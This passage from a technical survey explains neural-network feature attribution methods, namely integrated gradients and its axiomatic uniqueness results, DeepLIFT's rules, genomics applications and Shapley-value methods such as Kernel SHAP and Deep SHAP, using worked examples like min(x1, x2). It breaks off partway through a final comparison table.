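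The first step relied on a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman about cost sharing, the economics problem of how much each participant in a joint project should pay when the cost depends on everyone's demands. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero is the same as a solution that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974. In their solution, each participant pays its demand multiplied by the average marginal cost of that demand as all the demands grow from zero in the same proportion.

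*OperatorSHAP* (2026) describes how ordinary Shapley values approach the Aumann-Shapley value as the players are split into smaller and smaller pieces. When thousands of tiny pieces of x1 and x2 arrive in random order, roughly the same fraction of each feature is present at any time, so the route stays close to the straight line. This is why the min example gives (0.5, 0.5) when features arrive whole and (1, 0) when they arrive gradually.

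### The counterexamples

Both steps of the uniqueness argument are wrong as stated. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that Friedman's theorem does not carry over to neural networks. The theorem concerns sharing the cost of a project, which never falls as demand grows, so it considers only functions that never decrease and cost shares that are never negative. A network's output can decrease as an input grows, and attributions can be negative, which allows methods that the theorem excludes.

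For example, take x1 × x2 again, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Let the path raise x1 to 2, then raise x2 to 1, then lower x1 to 1. The output rises from 0 to 2 while x2 moves and falls to 1 while x1 moves back, so the scores are (−1, 2). A method that uses such detours satisfies all four axioms, but it gives x1 a negative score even though raising x1 never lowers the output here. No path that moves each feature steadily towards its final value could produce this result, and neither could an average of such paths. Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether every method that satisfies the four axioms is an average over paths of some kind.

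Lerma and Lucas found the problem with the second step. Symmetry applies only when two features have the same baseline value and the same input value. It forces the path to be straight in those cases but doesn't constrain it in any others. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives an example in which a feature that changes by a total of d has changed by d × t^(d²) at time t. Two features that change by the same amount move together, so the method satisfies symmetry.

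In the min example, this path has x1 = t and x2 = 3t⁹. x2 grows slowly at first and stays smaller than x1 until t is about 0.87. The scores are therefore about (0.13, 0.87), almost the reverse of the (1, 0) given by the straight line. Yet this method also satisfies every axiom in the table. Lerma and Lucas call their counterexample artificial and see no reason to abandon straight lines. That is fair as practical advice, but the counterexample still shows that integrated gradients is not the only method that satisfies the original axioms.

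### The repaired theorems

Lundstrom and colleagues fixed the first step with an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, if the output never falls as features move from the baseline towards the input, no feature may get a negative score. This rules out the detour above. Together with completeness, linearity and dummy, the axiom allows only path methods in which each feature never moves away from its final value, and averages of those methods. The Shapley value is one of these averages, so more axioms are needed to single out integrated gradients.

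Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove four results of this kind. Each one adds a different requirement:

| Added requirement | What it means | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry and affine scale invariance | Changing a feature's units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, does not change the scores | A single path on which each feature moves steadily |
| Proportionality and affine scale invariance | If the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, scores are proportional to the features' values | Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity |
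| Symmetric monotonicity | If one feature's gradient is never larger than another's, its score per unit of change is not larger either, even across two models | Linearity, dummy, completeness, and for ReLU networks non-decreasing positivity |
| Division by exponents | In a product of powers, each feature's share is proportional to its exponent | The scores of closer and closer polynomial approximations approach the scores of the function |

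The first result holds because one can choose units in which every feature goes from 0 to 1. All the features then have equal values at both ends, so symmetry forces them to move together in a straight line. The line stays straight after changing back to the original units. The bent path in the min example doesn't qualify because its shape depends on how much each feature changes, and therefore on the units.

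The last result applies directly only to smooth functions. For ReLU networks, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that if the line avoids the creases, the scores are the limit of the scores for smoothed versions of the network.

These theorems are sound, but how much they favour integrated gradients depends on whether one accepts the added requirement. For example, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) depends only on the sum of its inputs. At (1, 3), integrated gradients attributes 0.25 to x1 and 0.75 to x2, in proportion to their values, while the Shapley value attributes 0.5 to each because either feature alone could bring the output to 1. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality seems more sensible for dividing investment returns than for explaining a model.

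Dividing credit in proportion to the exponents is easier to defend. For x1¹⁰⁰ × x2 at (2, 2), integrated gradients gives x1 a share of 100/101, while the Shapley value again gives each feature half. Still, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think there is probably no single best attribution method. Researchers have proved that no cost-sharing method can satisfy every desirable property.

### Axioms instead of experiments

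Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they did not trust the available experiments. One kind of test, which Bach and colleagues used on digits, alters the highest-scored pixels. The altered picture may look like nothing in the training data, so the output could drop for that reason alone. Another test measures how much of the score falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. This penalises a correct attribution when the model uses context outside the box. The model may have used context in a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, for example, where the leaf also scored high. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of any experiment that would distinguish a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or an unnatural test image.

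An axiom avoids this problem because one can prove that a method satisfies it for every model. If an attribution then looks strange, the method has at least not violated any of the listed axioms. But the proof does not show that the axioms are the right ones. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* argues that completeness and a version of the dummy axiom are too restrictive, and keeps only linearity. The axioms also take the baseline as given, so they provide no basis for choosing between a black image and a blurred one.

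They also don't guarantee stable scores. For the function min(x1, x2), the output at (1, 1.01) is 1 and integrated gradients gives the scores (1, 0). At (1.01, 1), the output is still 1, but the scores become (0, 1). Lundstrom and colleagues prove that this oversensitivity can occur in ReLU networks but not in models whose gradient changes smoothly.

Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method also does not describe interactions between features or the logic of the network. For example, the scores of (1, 0) for min correctly divide the rise from 0 to 1, but a network that outputs x1 and ignores x2 would get the same scores. A reader could not tell from these scores that lowering x2 from 3 to 0 would bring the output of min down to 0.

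### Noise along the path

On photographs, integrated gradients often produces speckled heatmaps, with high scores scattered over the background. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) traced much of this to the part of the line where the output has almost stopped changing. They split the line where the output had completed 90% of its change and scored the two parts separately, using 2,500 ImageNet photographs and three networks.

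For the Inception-v3 network, the output reached the 90% mark after 28% of the line on average. By completeness, the scores from the remaining 72% add up to just a tenth of the total change, but their absolute size was about 2.5 times that of the scores from the first part. The gradients for single pixels stay far from zero even when the output is flat, and their positive and negative effects cancel in the total but not in the heatmap. The flat part of the line therefore dominates the heatmap, although the method was supposed to make it harmless.

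Miglani and colleagues also compared the two parts by removing the highest- and lowest-scored pixels. On all three networks, the gap between the resulting outputs was larger for the first part alone than for the full line. Dropping the flat part seems to make the ranking of pixels more faithful, but it loses about 10% of the total. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) shows that giving some parts of the line more weight than others also generally breaks completeness.

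The attributions add up to the same total whichever path is taken from the baseline to the input. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) chooses a path that avoids changing a pixel while the output is very sensitive to it. At each step, it moves only the pixels with the smallest gradients, about 10% of those that haven't yet reached their final values, towards those values. The heatmaps were less noisy, and the method outperformed related ones in nearly all of the paper's experiments. But because the path depends on the model, the method loses linearity, meaning that the attributions for the sum of two models no longer equal the sum of their separate attributions.

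Other variants use different paths. According to *FRInGe* (2026), Blur Integrated Gradients follows a path from a blurred image to a sharp one, while Geodesic Integrated Gradients replaces the straight line with the shortest path under a measure of distance that depends on the model's gradients.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* that, once a path is chosen, the path integral is the only way to divide the credit that satisfies a short list of axioms. They conclude that researchers should work on choosing the path rather than changing the formula. They propose using a generative model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic images, and following the route by which noise would become the given input. In the ideal version of their theory, that route is again a straight line, but each input has its own baseline.

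## DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT runs a network on the input and on the baseline and records how much each neuron's activation changes between the two. It then distributes the change in the output among the features in one backward pass, much as LRP distributes relevance. Shrikumar and colleagues designed it to deal with saturation without the many gradient calculations that integrated gradients needs.

If a neuron t has the value t⁰ on the baseline, its change is Δt = t − t⁰. Each neuron xᵢ in a layer below gets a contribution score C(xᵢ→t), which is the part of Δt that DeepLIFT attributes to the change in xᵢ. The scores must account for the whole change:

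C(x1→t) + … + C(xn→t) = Δt

Shrikumar and colleagues call this property summation-to-delta. When t is the output and the xᵢ are the features, it is the same as completeness. A bias has the same value in both runs, so it never gets a score. This avoids LRP's problem in the saturation example, where the bias received all the credit.

### Multipliers and the chain rule

To get from the output back to the features, DeepLIFT uses multipliers. The multiplier is the contribution per unit of change:

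m(x→t) = C(x→t) / Δx

A gradient is the same kind of ratio for a vanishingly small change, and multipliers combine the way gradients do. If x affects t through the neurons y1, …, yk, then:

m(x→t) = Σⱼ m(x→yⱼ) × m(yⱼ→t)

This chain rule preserves the total. Multiplying both sides by Δx and summing over the lower neurons gives Σⱼ m(yⱼ→t) × Δyⱼ, because the contributions to each yⱼ add up to Δyⱼ. That sum equals Δt. DeepLIFT therefore needs rules only for single steps, and an ordinary network has two kinds.

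The Linear rule covers weighted sums. If z = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, then Δz = Σᵢ wᵢΔxᵢ, so each input contributes wᵢΔxᵢ and its multiplier is wᵢ.

The Rescale rule covers functions of one input, such as the ReLU. If y = f(z), all of the change in y must come from z, so:

m(z→y) = Δy / Δz

When Δz is close to 0, the software uses the gradient instead, to avoid dividing by a tiny number.

In the saturation example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0 as x goes from its reference value of 0 to 2. The ReLU's multiplier is −1/−2 = 0.5, although its gradient at x = 2 is 0. The weights before and after the ReLU are both −1, so the multiplier for x is also 0.5 and its score is 0.5 × 2 = 1.

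Shrikumar and colleagues also use a single ReLU with a bias of −10, which is the function ReLU(x − 10) from earlier. With a baseline of 0, the scores are:

| x | Output | Gradient × input | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10.1 | 0.1 | 10.1 | 0.1 |
| 11 | 1 | 11 | 1 |

For the function max(0, x − 10), the gradient × input score for x jumps from 0 to 10 as x passes 10, and a score of −10 for the bias offsets the jump. With a reference of x = 0, the DeepLIFT score for x rises continuously from 0. At x = 11, the multiplier is 1/11, so the score is 1. Completeness alone guarantees this result because a single feature must receive the whole change in output. DeepLIFT's rules matter only when that change is divided among several features.

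### How Rescale differs from integrated gradients

Ancona and colleagues proved that Rescale amounts to backpropagation with each nonlinearity's gradient replaced by its average slope between the baseline and the input. Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient of the whole network. The two methods can give different results because the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages.

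At (3, 1), with a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both of the equivalent networks from the LRP section. Rescale gives (1.5, −0.5) for ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) but (2, −1) for ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2)), so it breaks implementation invariance. Still, Ancona and colleagues found that Rescale approximated integrated gradients well in most of their tests, especially on simple models.

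The approximation failed in recurrent networks, which multiply neurons together. For example, ReLU(x1 − 1) × ReLU(x2) outputs 2 × 2 = 4 at (3, 2), but using the ordinary gradient for the multiplication gives each feature a score of 4, for a total of 8. Shrikumar and colleagues had already addressed this in the 2016 version of DeepLIFT by splitting the effect of changing both factors equally between them, which gives each feature a score of 2 here. Not all software does this, so the total is worth checking. *Tutorial A3* for tangermeme, a current genomics package, describes an automatic warning when the scores do not add up.

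### RevealCancel

For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), Rescale gives attributions of (1, 0) in both networks. In network A, x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2), the ReLU outputs 0 for both the baseline and the input, so its multiplier is 0 and x1 gets the full attribution of 1. In network B, x2 − ReLU(x2 − x1), the ReLU's multiplier is 1. x2 contributes 3 directly and −3 through the ReLU, so its attribution is 0, and x1 gets 1 through the ReLU.

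Shrikumar and colleagues consider this misleading, because both inputs matter to a minimum. Their RevealCancel rule separates the positive and negative terms that reach a neuron. Let Δz⁺ be the sum of the positive terms and Δz⁻ the sum of the negative ones. The rule measures the effect of each part both when it arrives alone and when it arrives after the other, and takes the average:

Δy⁺ = ½[f(z⁰ + Δz⁺) − f(z⁰)] + ½[f(z⁰ + Δz⁻ + Δz⁺) − f(z⁰ + Δz⁻)]

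Δy⁻ = ½[f(z⁰ + Δz⁻) − f(z⁰)] + ½[f(z⁰ + Δz⁺ + Δz⁻) − f(z⁰ + Δz⁺)]

The two parts then have separate multipliers, Δy⁺/Δz⁺ and Δy⁻/Δz⁻. In network A, the ReLU receives +1 from x1 and −3 from x2:

| Part | Effect if +1 arrives first | Effect if −3 arrives first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 from x1 | +1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| −3 from x2 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |

If we add the +1 first, the ReLU turns on, and adding the −3 turns it off again. If we add the −3 first, the ReLU stays off. The network subtracts the ReLU from x1, so x1 scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and x2 scores 0 + 0.5 = 0.5. Network B gives the same scores.

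These are the Shapley values for min, but RevealCancel does not always give Shapley values. It averages over only two groups of terms and divides the credit within each group in proportion to the size of the terms. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) at (1, 3), both features push the ReLU's input down, so they fall into the same group. RevealCancel gives (0.25, 0.75), as integrated gradients does, while the Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5).

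Shrikumar and colleagues prefer Rescale to RevealCancel when activity below a neuron's threshold is merely noise. Suppose a neuron detects a pattern and fires only when its input exceeds 5, so f(z) = ReLU(z − 5). A random stretch of input contributes +7 and −4, for a total of 3, so the neuron stays off. Rescale gives both contributions a score of 0, while RevealCancel gives them +1 and −1 because the +7 alone would have turned the neuron on.

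The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so the formulas can't distinguish a meaningful cancellation from a chance one. The ReLU in network A is also off, but there the cancelled parts are what the user wants to see. The user therefore has to judge what each layer is doing.

### Logits and probabilities

Shrikumar and colleagues attribute the logit rather than the probability because a feature's share of the probability can shrink when other features add evidence, as in the earlier example with x1 + x2. With Rescale, attributing the probability instead multiplies every score in a prediction by the same factor, which differs between predictions. The ranking within a prediction stays the same, but scores are no longer comparable across predictions.

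With more than two classes, adding the same amount to every class's logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a feature could have a large score for "cat" only because it raises every logit. Shrikumar and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the feature's average contribution over the classes. If a feature contributes 4, 1 and 1 to three logits, the average is 2 and the corrected scores are 2, −1 and −1.

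The logit seems the better default, but scores based on it may mislead someone who wants to know what made the model confident. A feature that raises the logit from 10 to 20 gets a score of 10, even though the probability was already 0.99995 without the feature.

### Turning one digit into another

To compare the methods, Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network on MNIST digits and tried to turn one digit into another by erasing pixels. To turn an 8 into a 3, for example, they subtracted each pixel's score for "3" from its score for "8", then erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 pixels (20% of the image). They judged each method by how far the network's log-odds moved from the original digit towards the target, over 1,000 test images of the original digit.

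RevealCancel did better than the gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients. Replacing it with Rescale on some layers made the results worse. Using 10 steps instead of 5 for integrated gradients made little difference, so its worse results probably weren't due to a coarse approximation of the integral.

This is decent evidence that RevealCancel found pixels the network relied on. However, the test erased pixels by setting them to black, which was also the baseline, so it suited methods that measure contributions against black. It also covered only one small network.

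### Planted DNA motifs

The DNA experiment was closer to a test with a known answer. Proteins that regulate genes bind to short DNA patterns called motifs. Shrikumar and colleagues generated random sequences of 200 letters and inserted up to three copies of the motifs for two such proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. Equal numbers of sequences had both motifs, only GATA1, only TAL1, or neither. One network learned three tasks: detecting GATA1, TAL1, and both together.

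A good attribution should give TAL1 motifs high scores for the TAL1 task and low scores for the GATA1 task. For the combined task, both motifs should score high, and higher when they occur together. Strong matches to a motif should also score higher than weak ones.

Gradient × input failed on the last point. Its scores jumped at a certain strength of match and then barely increased, much like the ReLU with a bias of −10. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients, gave TAL1 positive scores for the GATA1 task. For the combined task, gradient × input, integrated gradients and Rescale sometimes gave a clear TAL1 motif a score of 0 or less, as expected from the min example, because a network that needs both motifs behaves somewhat like a minimum.

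RevealCancel found those motifs but produced more noise when applied to every layer. The best version made the judgement about cancellation separately for each layer, using RevealCancel on the fully connected layer, which combines the evidence, and Rescale on the convolutional layers, where neurons that don't fire may only be responding to noise.

The researchers knew which motifs they had planted, but not exactly how the network used them. If the network relied on only part of a motif, a faithful attribution would look incomplete. This is less likely to explain an attribution that misses TAL1 altogether, since the network could not have solved the combined task reliably without it.

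### Use in genomics since 2025

DeepLIFT has lasted in genomics, though mostly not in the form that did best in 2017. The original software, Kundaje Lab's *DeepLIFT*, offers the mixture of rules as its default for genomics, but according to its documentation, the main alternative packages lack RevealCancel. Captum, a widely used PyTorch library, supports only Rescale, according to its *DeepLift* documentation. Many researchers now average Rescale scores over several baselines, a method called Deep SHAP. RevealCancel's successes on digits and planted motifs are therefore not evidence for the scores that most of these researchers compute.

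The baselines are usually shuffled copies of the sequence that keep the frequency of each pair of neighbouring letters but break up the motifs. One copy is not enough, because wherever it has the same letter as the original, the change is 0 and so is the score. *MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon* describes the common choice of 20 copies, which Pampari, Shcherbina and colleagues (2025) also used in *ChromBPNet*.

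ChromBPNet is a network that predicts how accessible each part of a DNA sequence is to proteins. Pampari and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences with DeepLIFT and used TF-MoDISco to group recurring high-scoring stretches into motifs. The motifs for a region's total accessibility matched proteins known to control it. Several motifs for the detailed shape of the signal matched no known protein and instead resembled the sequence preferences of Tn5, the enzyme that cuts the DNA in the laboratory measurement, so the network had learned an artefact of the experiment. The researchers then trained a separate model to capture the enzyme's preferences and used DeepLIFT again to check that it had not also learned real motifs.

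Here people learned something they could act on from the attributions, but they needed thousands of them, a clustering program and knowledge of the enzyme. A single score per letter can also hide an effect. *Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models* (McAnany, Weilert and colleagues, 2026) describes a repeated CA pattern that lowers accessibility at its centre and raises it on either side. In one region, these effects cancelled, so the pattern's score for total accessibility was near zero. Both effects appeared when the researchers scored each output position separately. Simulated mutations at 712 sites removed the dip at the centre but barely changed total accessibility, so the near-zero score had been correct for that output.

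Evidence on the faithfulness of DeepLIFT in genomics is mixed. *Position* (2026) ran a deletion test that masked the highest-scored letters of DNA sequences. The prediction fell fastest when the scores came from in silico mutagenesis, which changes each letter in turn and reruns the network. DeepLIFT's scores produced one of the slowest falls. No method was consistently best across tasks. Mutagenesis has some advantage in such a test because it also works by altering letters. It needs three extra predictions per position, so one compromise is to use it as a check on DeepLIFT. *UniChrom* did this for a short region, where both methods and a test that deleted whole segments identified the same nine letters.

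Retraining can change the findings too. *Cooperativity enables widespread role of low-affinity motifs in chromatin accessibility* left out of its later analysis one motif that did not appear reliably across models trained on different parts of the data.

Even reliable scores leave much of the interpretation to the reader. *SeqMaestro* (2026) gives the example of a network that predicts how the protein PTBP1 regulates exons, the segments of a gene that cells join together. Scoring 200 positions for each of 618 exons produces 123,600 numbers. Averaging them shows which positions matter most, but inferring from the scores how the network combines those positions is very hard. TF-MoDISco reduced the scores to three motifs, but counting matches to those motifs discards the location of each match.

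## Shapley values and SHAP

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among the players in a cooperative game. To explain a prediction, researchers treat the features as players and the model's output as the payoff. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution to the output over every order in which the features can be added. DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule also averages over orders, but only the two in which positive and negative terms can reach a single neuron.

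This requires an output for every subset S of the features. A value function v(S) gives the model's output when only the features in S are known. The simplest value function sets every unknown feature to its baseline value. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) calls the resulting scores Baseline Shapley.

Suppose the features arrive one at a time, each switching from its baseline value to its actual value. The change in the output when a feature arrives is its marginal contribution, and its Shapley value is the average of this contribution over all orders of arrival. For min(x1, x2) with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), there are two orders:

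| Order of arrival | Contribution of x1 | Contribution of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | 0 | 1 |
| x2, then x1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The contributions add up to the total change in every order, so their averages do too, and the scores are complete.

With n features there are n! orders, but a feature's contribution depends only on which features arrived before it, not on how those features were ordered. Grouping the orders by that subset gives the usual formula:

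φᵢ = Σ over S not containing i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of features in S. The first factorial counts the ways to order the features that arrive before i, and the second counts the ways to order those that arrive after it. With three features, the weight is 1/3 when i arrives first, 1/6 for each of the two subsets with one earlier feature, and 1/3 when i arrives last. Every subset size therefore has the same total weight.

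### Additive explanations

Lundberg and Lee treat an explanation as a small model in its own right:

g(z) = φ0 + φ1z1 + … + φMzM

Each zᵢ is 1 if feature i is known and 0 if not, M is the number of features, and φ0 is the output when no feature is known. Lundberg and Lee call any method that produces such a model an additive feature attribution method, and place six existing methods in this class.

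The six methods unified in "A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" include DeepLIFT, LRP and LIME. The paper treats LRP as DeepLIFT with every neuron's reference activation fixed at 0. LIME alters the input in many ways, records the model's outputs and fits a linear model to them. The other three methods already used Shapley values. Shapley regression values retrain the model on every subset of features, while Shapley sampling values and quantitative input influence avoid retraining by filling in missing features from data.

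Membership in this class is a weak condition, because any list of scores can serve as φ1 to φM. LRP is equivalent to DeepLIFT only under its basic rule, not under the gamma or positive-only rules. Lundberg and Lee's more substantial claim is that only one member of the class has all three properties they consider desirable.

### The SHAP theorem

The three properties are:

- **Local accuracy:** φ0 plus the scores equals the model's output for the input. This is completeness, with φ0 as the output at the baseline.
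- **Missingness:** a feature that is already missing from the input gets a score of 0.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a feature's marginal contribution rises or stays the same for every subset of the other features, its score does not fall.

Lundberg and Lee state that the Shapley values are the only additive explanation with all three properties, citing a 1985 result by the economist Peyton Young. They conclude that any method that gives different scores must violate local accuracy or consistency.

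The theorem is false as stated, because it also needs symmetry, which requires that two features get the same score if they make the same contribution to every subset of the others. Lundberg and Lee had listed symmetry as a separate assumption in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), but a year later they argued that consistency implies it. Sundararajan and Najmi give a counterexample that uses one fixed order of arrival instead of averaging over all orders. If x1 always arrives first, the scores for min are (0, 1). These scores add up to 1 and are consistent, since a contribution that rises for every subset also rises for the one subset that the fixed order uses. However, they violate symmetry, because the two features make identical contributions but get different scores.

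Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, proves a corrected theorem that includes symmetry. Hardly anyone would object to this added condition, which requires that features that contribute equally get equal scores.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem determines how to divide the credit for a given value function v, but not which value function to use. In the min example, changing the baseline from (0, 0) to (0, 2) changes the Shapley values to (1, 0), although the function, the input and the axioms are the same. If x1 arrives first, it raises the output from min(0, 2) = 0 to min(1, 2) = 1, and x2 then adds nothing. If x2 arrives first, the output stays at 0 until x1 arrives and raises it to 1.

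SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses the model's expected output given the known features as its value function. Software usually approximates this by filling in the unknown features from a background distribution, and the two versions can give different scores when features are correlated. Sarpong and Commey consider the value function often the most consequential choice in this family of methods. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the variety of value functions makes the uniqueness result meaningless. That seems too strong, because the theorem still rules out other ways of dividing the credit for a given value function. But the claim that SHAP is the only method that satisfies the axioms is not a reason to trust a particular set of SHAP scores.

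### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values for any model, using only its inputs and outputs. It samples subsets of the features, runs the model on each one with the other features filled in, and fits the additive model g to the results by weighted linear regression. Lundberg and Lee prove that the coefficients are the Shapley values if the regression includes every subset and weights them as follows:

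π(S) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|) ]

C(M, |S|) is the number of subsets of size |S|. The weight is infinite for the empty subset and the full set, which forces g to match the model exactly on both. Among the other subsets, the smallest and largest get the most weight. With ten features, a subset of one or nine features has a weight of 0.1, while a subset of five has a weight of about 0.0014.

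LIME fits the same kind of linear model, but it usually gives less weight to samples with more features removed. This can change the explanation considerably. In Lundberg and Lee's 2016 experiments on a decision tree with ten features, LIME's weighting reversed the direction of some estimated effects.

The min example is small enough to solve by hand. The model outputs 0 when neither feature is known, 0 when only one is known, and 1 when both are. The two infinite weights require φ0 = 0 and φ1 + φ2 = 1. Each single-feature subset has a weight of (2 − 1) / (2 × 1 × 1) = 1/2, so the regression minimises:

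½(0 − φ1)² + ½(0 − φ2)²

Substituting φ2 = 1 − φ1 gives ½φ1² + ½(1 − φ1)². Its derivative is φ1 − (1 − φ1), which is 0 when φ1 = 0.5. The scores are therefore (0.5, 0.5), as before.

However, the fitted model approximates min poorly. It predicts 0.5 when only x1 is known, but the real output is 0. The kernel guarantees that the coefficients are the Shapley values, but not that a reader can use them to predict the original model's output when some features are missing.

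### Cost and sampling error

An exact calculation needs the model's output for all 2^M subsets of M features, which is about a million subsets for 20 features and 10³⁰ for 100. If the value function averages over 100 background inputs, each subset takes 100 runs of the model. For photographs, users often reduce the number of features by grouping pixels into patches. Van Batenburg's illustration divides a picture into four squares, which leaves 16 subsets but gives all the pixels in a square a single score.

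The alternative is to sample. The oldest approach draws random orders of arrival and averages the marginal contributions. The estimates are right on average but can vary a lot from one sample to the next. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) traces this to large marginal contributions, because the variance depends on their squares. According to *PolySHAP* (2026), direct sampling methods use each model output to estimate at most two features' scores, whereas Kernel SHAP's regression uses every output to estimate all of them.

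Kernel SHAP's sampling error comes from interactions between features. *Shapley Values* (2025) shows that if the value function is linear, the estimate is exact once the sample contains enough different subsets to determine the coefficients. When features interact, the estimate depends on which subsets are sampled.

A simple improvement is to sample subsets in pairs, so that whenever the sample includes S, it also includes the subset of all the features not in S. Practitioners knew that this helped, and Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why. Any value function is the sum of an even part, which is the same for S and its complement, and an odd part, which has opposite signs for the two:

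v_odd(S) = ½[v(S) − v(complement of S)]

The even part does not affect the Shapley values. If adding feature i to S changes the even part by some amount, then adding i to the set of all other features not in S changes it by the same amount in the opposite direction. The formula gives both changes the same weight, so they cancel. The difference between the two outputs in a pair depends only on the odd part. With paired sampling, Kernel SHAP is exact even when features interact, as long as they interact only two at a time.

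Fumagalli and colleagues used this result to build an estimator called OddSHAP. It fits decision trees to the sampled outputs to find the most important interactions, then runs a regression using only odd terms. They compared it with ten other estimators on eight tasks, allowing roughly 100 model evaluations per feature. The table shows four of the methods, with the error for a crime dataset that has 101 features:

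| Estimator | How it works | Average rank over eight tasks | Mean squared error, crime data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OddSHAP | Regression on selected odd terms | 1.50 | 0.13 |
| Regression MSR | Fits a model to the outputs, then corrects its errors by sampling | 2.62 | 0.56 |
| Leverage SHAP | Kernel SHAP with a better choice of subsets | 3.25 | 0.75 |
| Permutation sampling | Averages over random orders | 5.62 | 2.7 |

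Regression MSR had smaller errors than OddSHAP on the benchmark's language model and image model. On the crime data, permutation sampling had about 20 times OddSHAP's error with the same number of evaluations, so the choice of estimator can greatly affect accuracy.

All of these methods decide how to sample without looking at the model's outputs. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses each new pair of subsets by how much it is expected to reduce the remaining uncertainty about the scores. Choosing this way takes time, so the method is worthwhile only when the model is slow. In the paper's experiments, it beat the other estimators in the same total time when a single evaluation took at least about a tenth of a second and a few thousand evaluations were enough.

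Users often don't know how large the error in their scores is. *Verified SHAP* (2026) points out that a single run of Kernel SHAP doesn't show how much its estimates vary. Measuring this variation by repeating the run 100 times took between 123 and 351 seconds on three datasets. *Verified SHAP* instead calculates exact scores for a neural network, or upper and lower bounds guaranteed to contain them. This takes much longer than a single Kernel SHAP run, but it rules out sampling error as the explanation for an odd-looking score.

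### Methods for particular models

Shapley values take much less computation when the structure of the model is known. For a linear model with independent features, each feature's score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, as in the earlier comparison with an average investor. For models made of decision trees, Tree SHAP uses the branches to calculate exact values without going through every subset of features.

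Deep SHAP is the version of SHAP for neural networks. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee observed that the Shapley values of a single component, such as a ReLU or a unit that takes a maximum, are easy to calculate. Deep SHAP divides each value by the change in the corresponding input to get a multiplier, then uses DeepLIFT's chain rule to combine the multipliers into feature scores.

The original version of Deep SHAP used the average input as its only baseline. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2019) identifies this as a problem and replaces the average input with a background distribution. Deep SHAP now calculates a set of scores for each background input and averages the sets. According to the SHAP library's documentation, the averaged scores add up to the model's output for the input being explained minus its average output over the background inputs.

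Averaging the scores over several background inputs can give a different result from comparing with the average background input. Suppose the background for min consists of (0, 2) and (2, 0), whose average is (1, 1). The output at (1, 1) is 1, the same as at the input (1, 3), so comparing with the average gives scores of (0, 0). But min outputs 0 for both background inputs. Deep SHAP with the Rescale rule gives (1, 0) against the first and (−0.5, 1.5) against the second, for an average of (0.25, 0.75). These scores add up to 1, which is the difference between the output at (1, 3) and the average background output.

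Despite its name, Deep SHAP does not generally give Shapley values. With Rescale and the single baseline (0, 0), it gives the inputs of min the scores (1, 0), the same as DeepLIFT. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) attributes the difference to how the rules group a neuron's inputs. Rescale treats all of them as one player, while RevealCancel treats them as two. Using more groups would bring the scores closer to the Shapley values, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of groups.

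Working through components one at a time also makes the scores depend on how the network is built. Sundararajan and Najmi show this with the product x1 × x2 × x3, with every feature at 1 and a baseline of zeros. The Shapley values are 1/3 each. If the network first multiplies x1 by x2 and then the result by x3, Deep SHAP gives half the credit to x3 and splits the other half between x1 and x2, for scores of (1/4, 1/4, 1/2). If the network starts with x2 × x3, the scores are (1/2, 1/4, 1/4).

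*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes DeepLIFT's scores as biased estimates of Baseline Shapley values, and averaging them over a larger background generally does not remove the bias. Kernel SHAP's error disappears with enough samples, but evaluating them takes a lot of computation. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples when they explained handwritten digits with Kernel SHAP. They then masked pixels to turn 8s into 3s, and methods closer to the Shapley values did better, but they tested only 20 images.

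### The min example compared

The table collects the scores for min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), with (0, 0) as the baseline for the methods that use one.

| Method | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| LRP, basic rule | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
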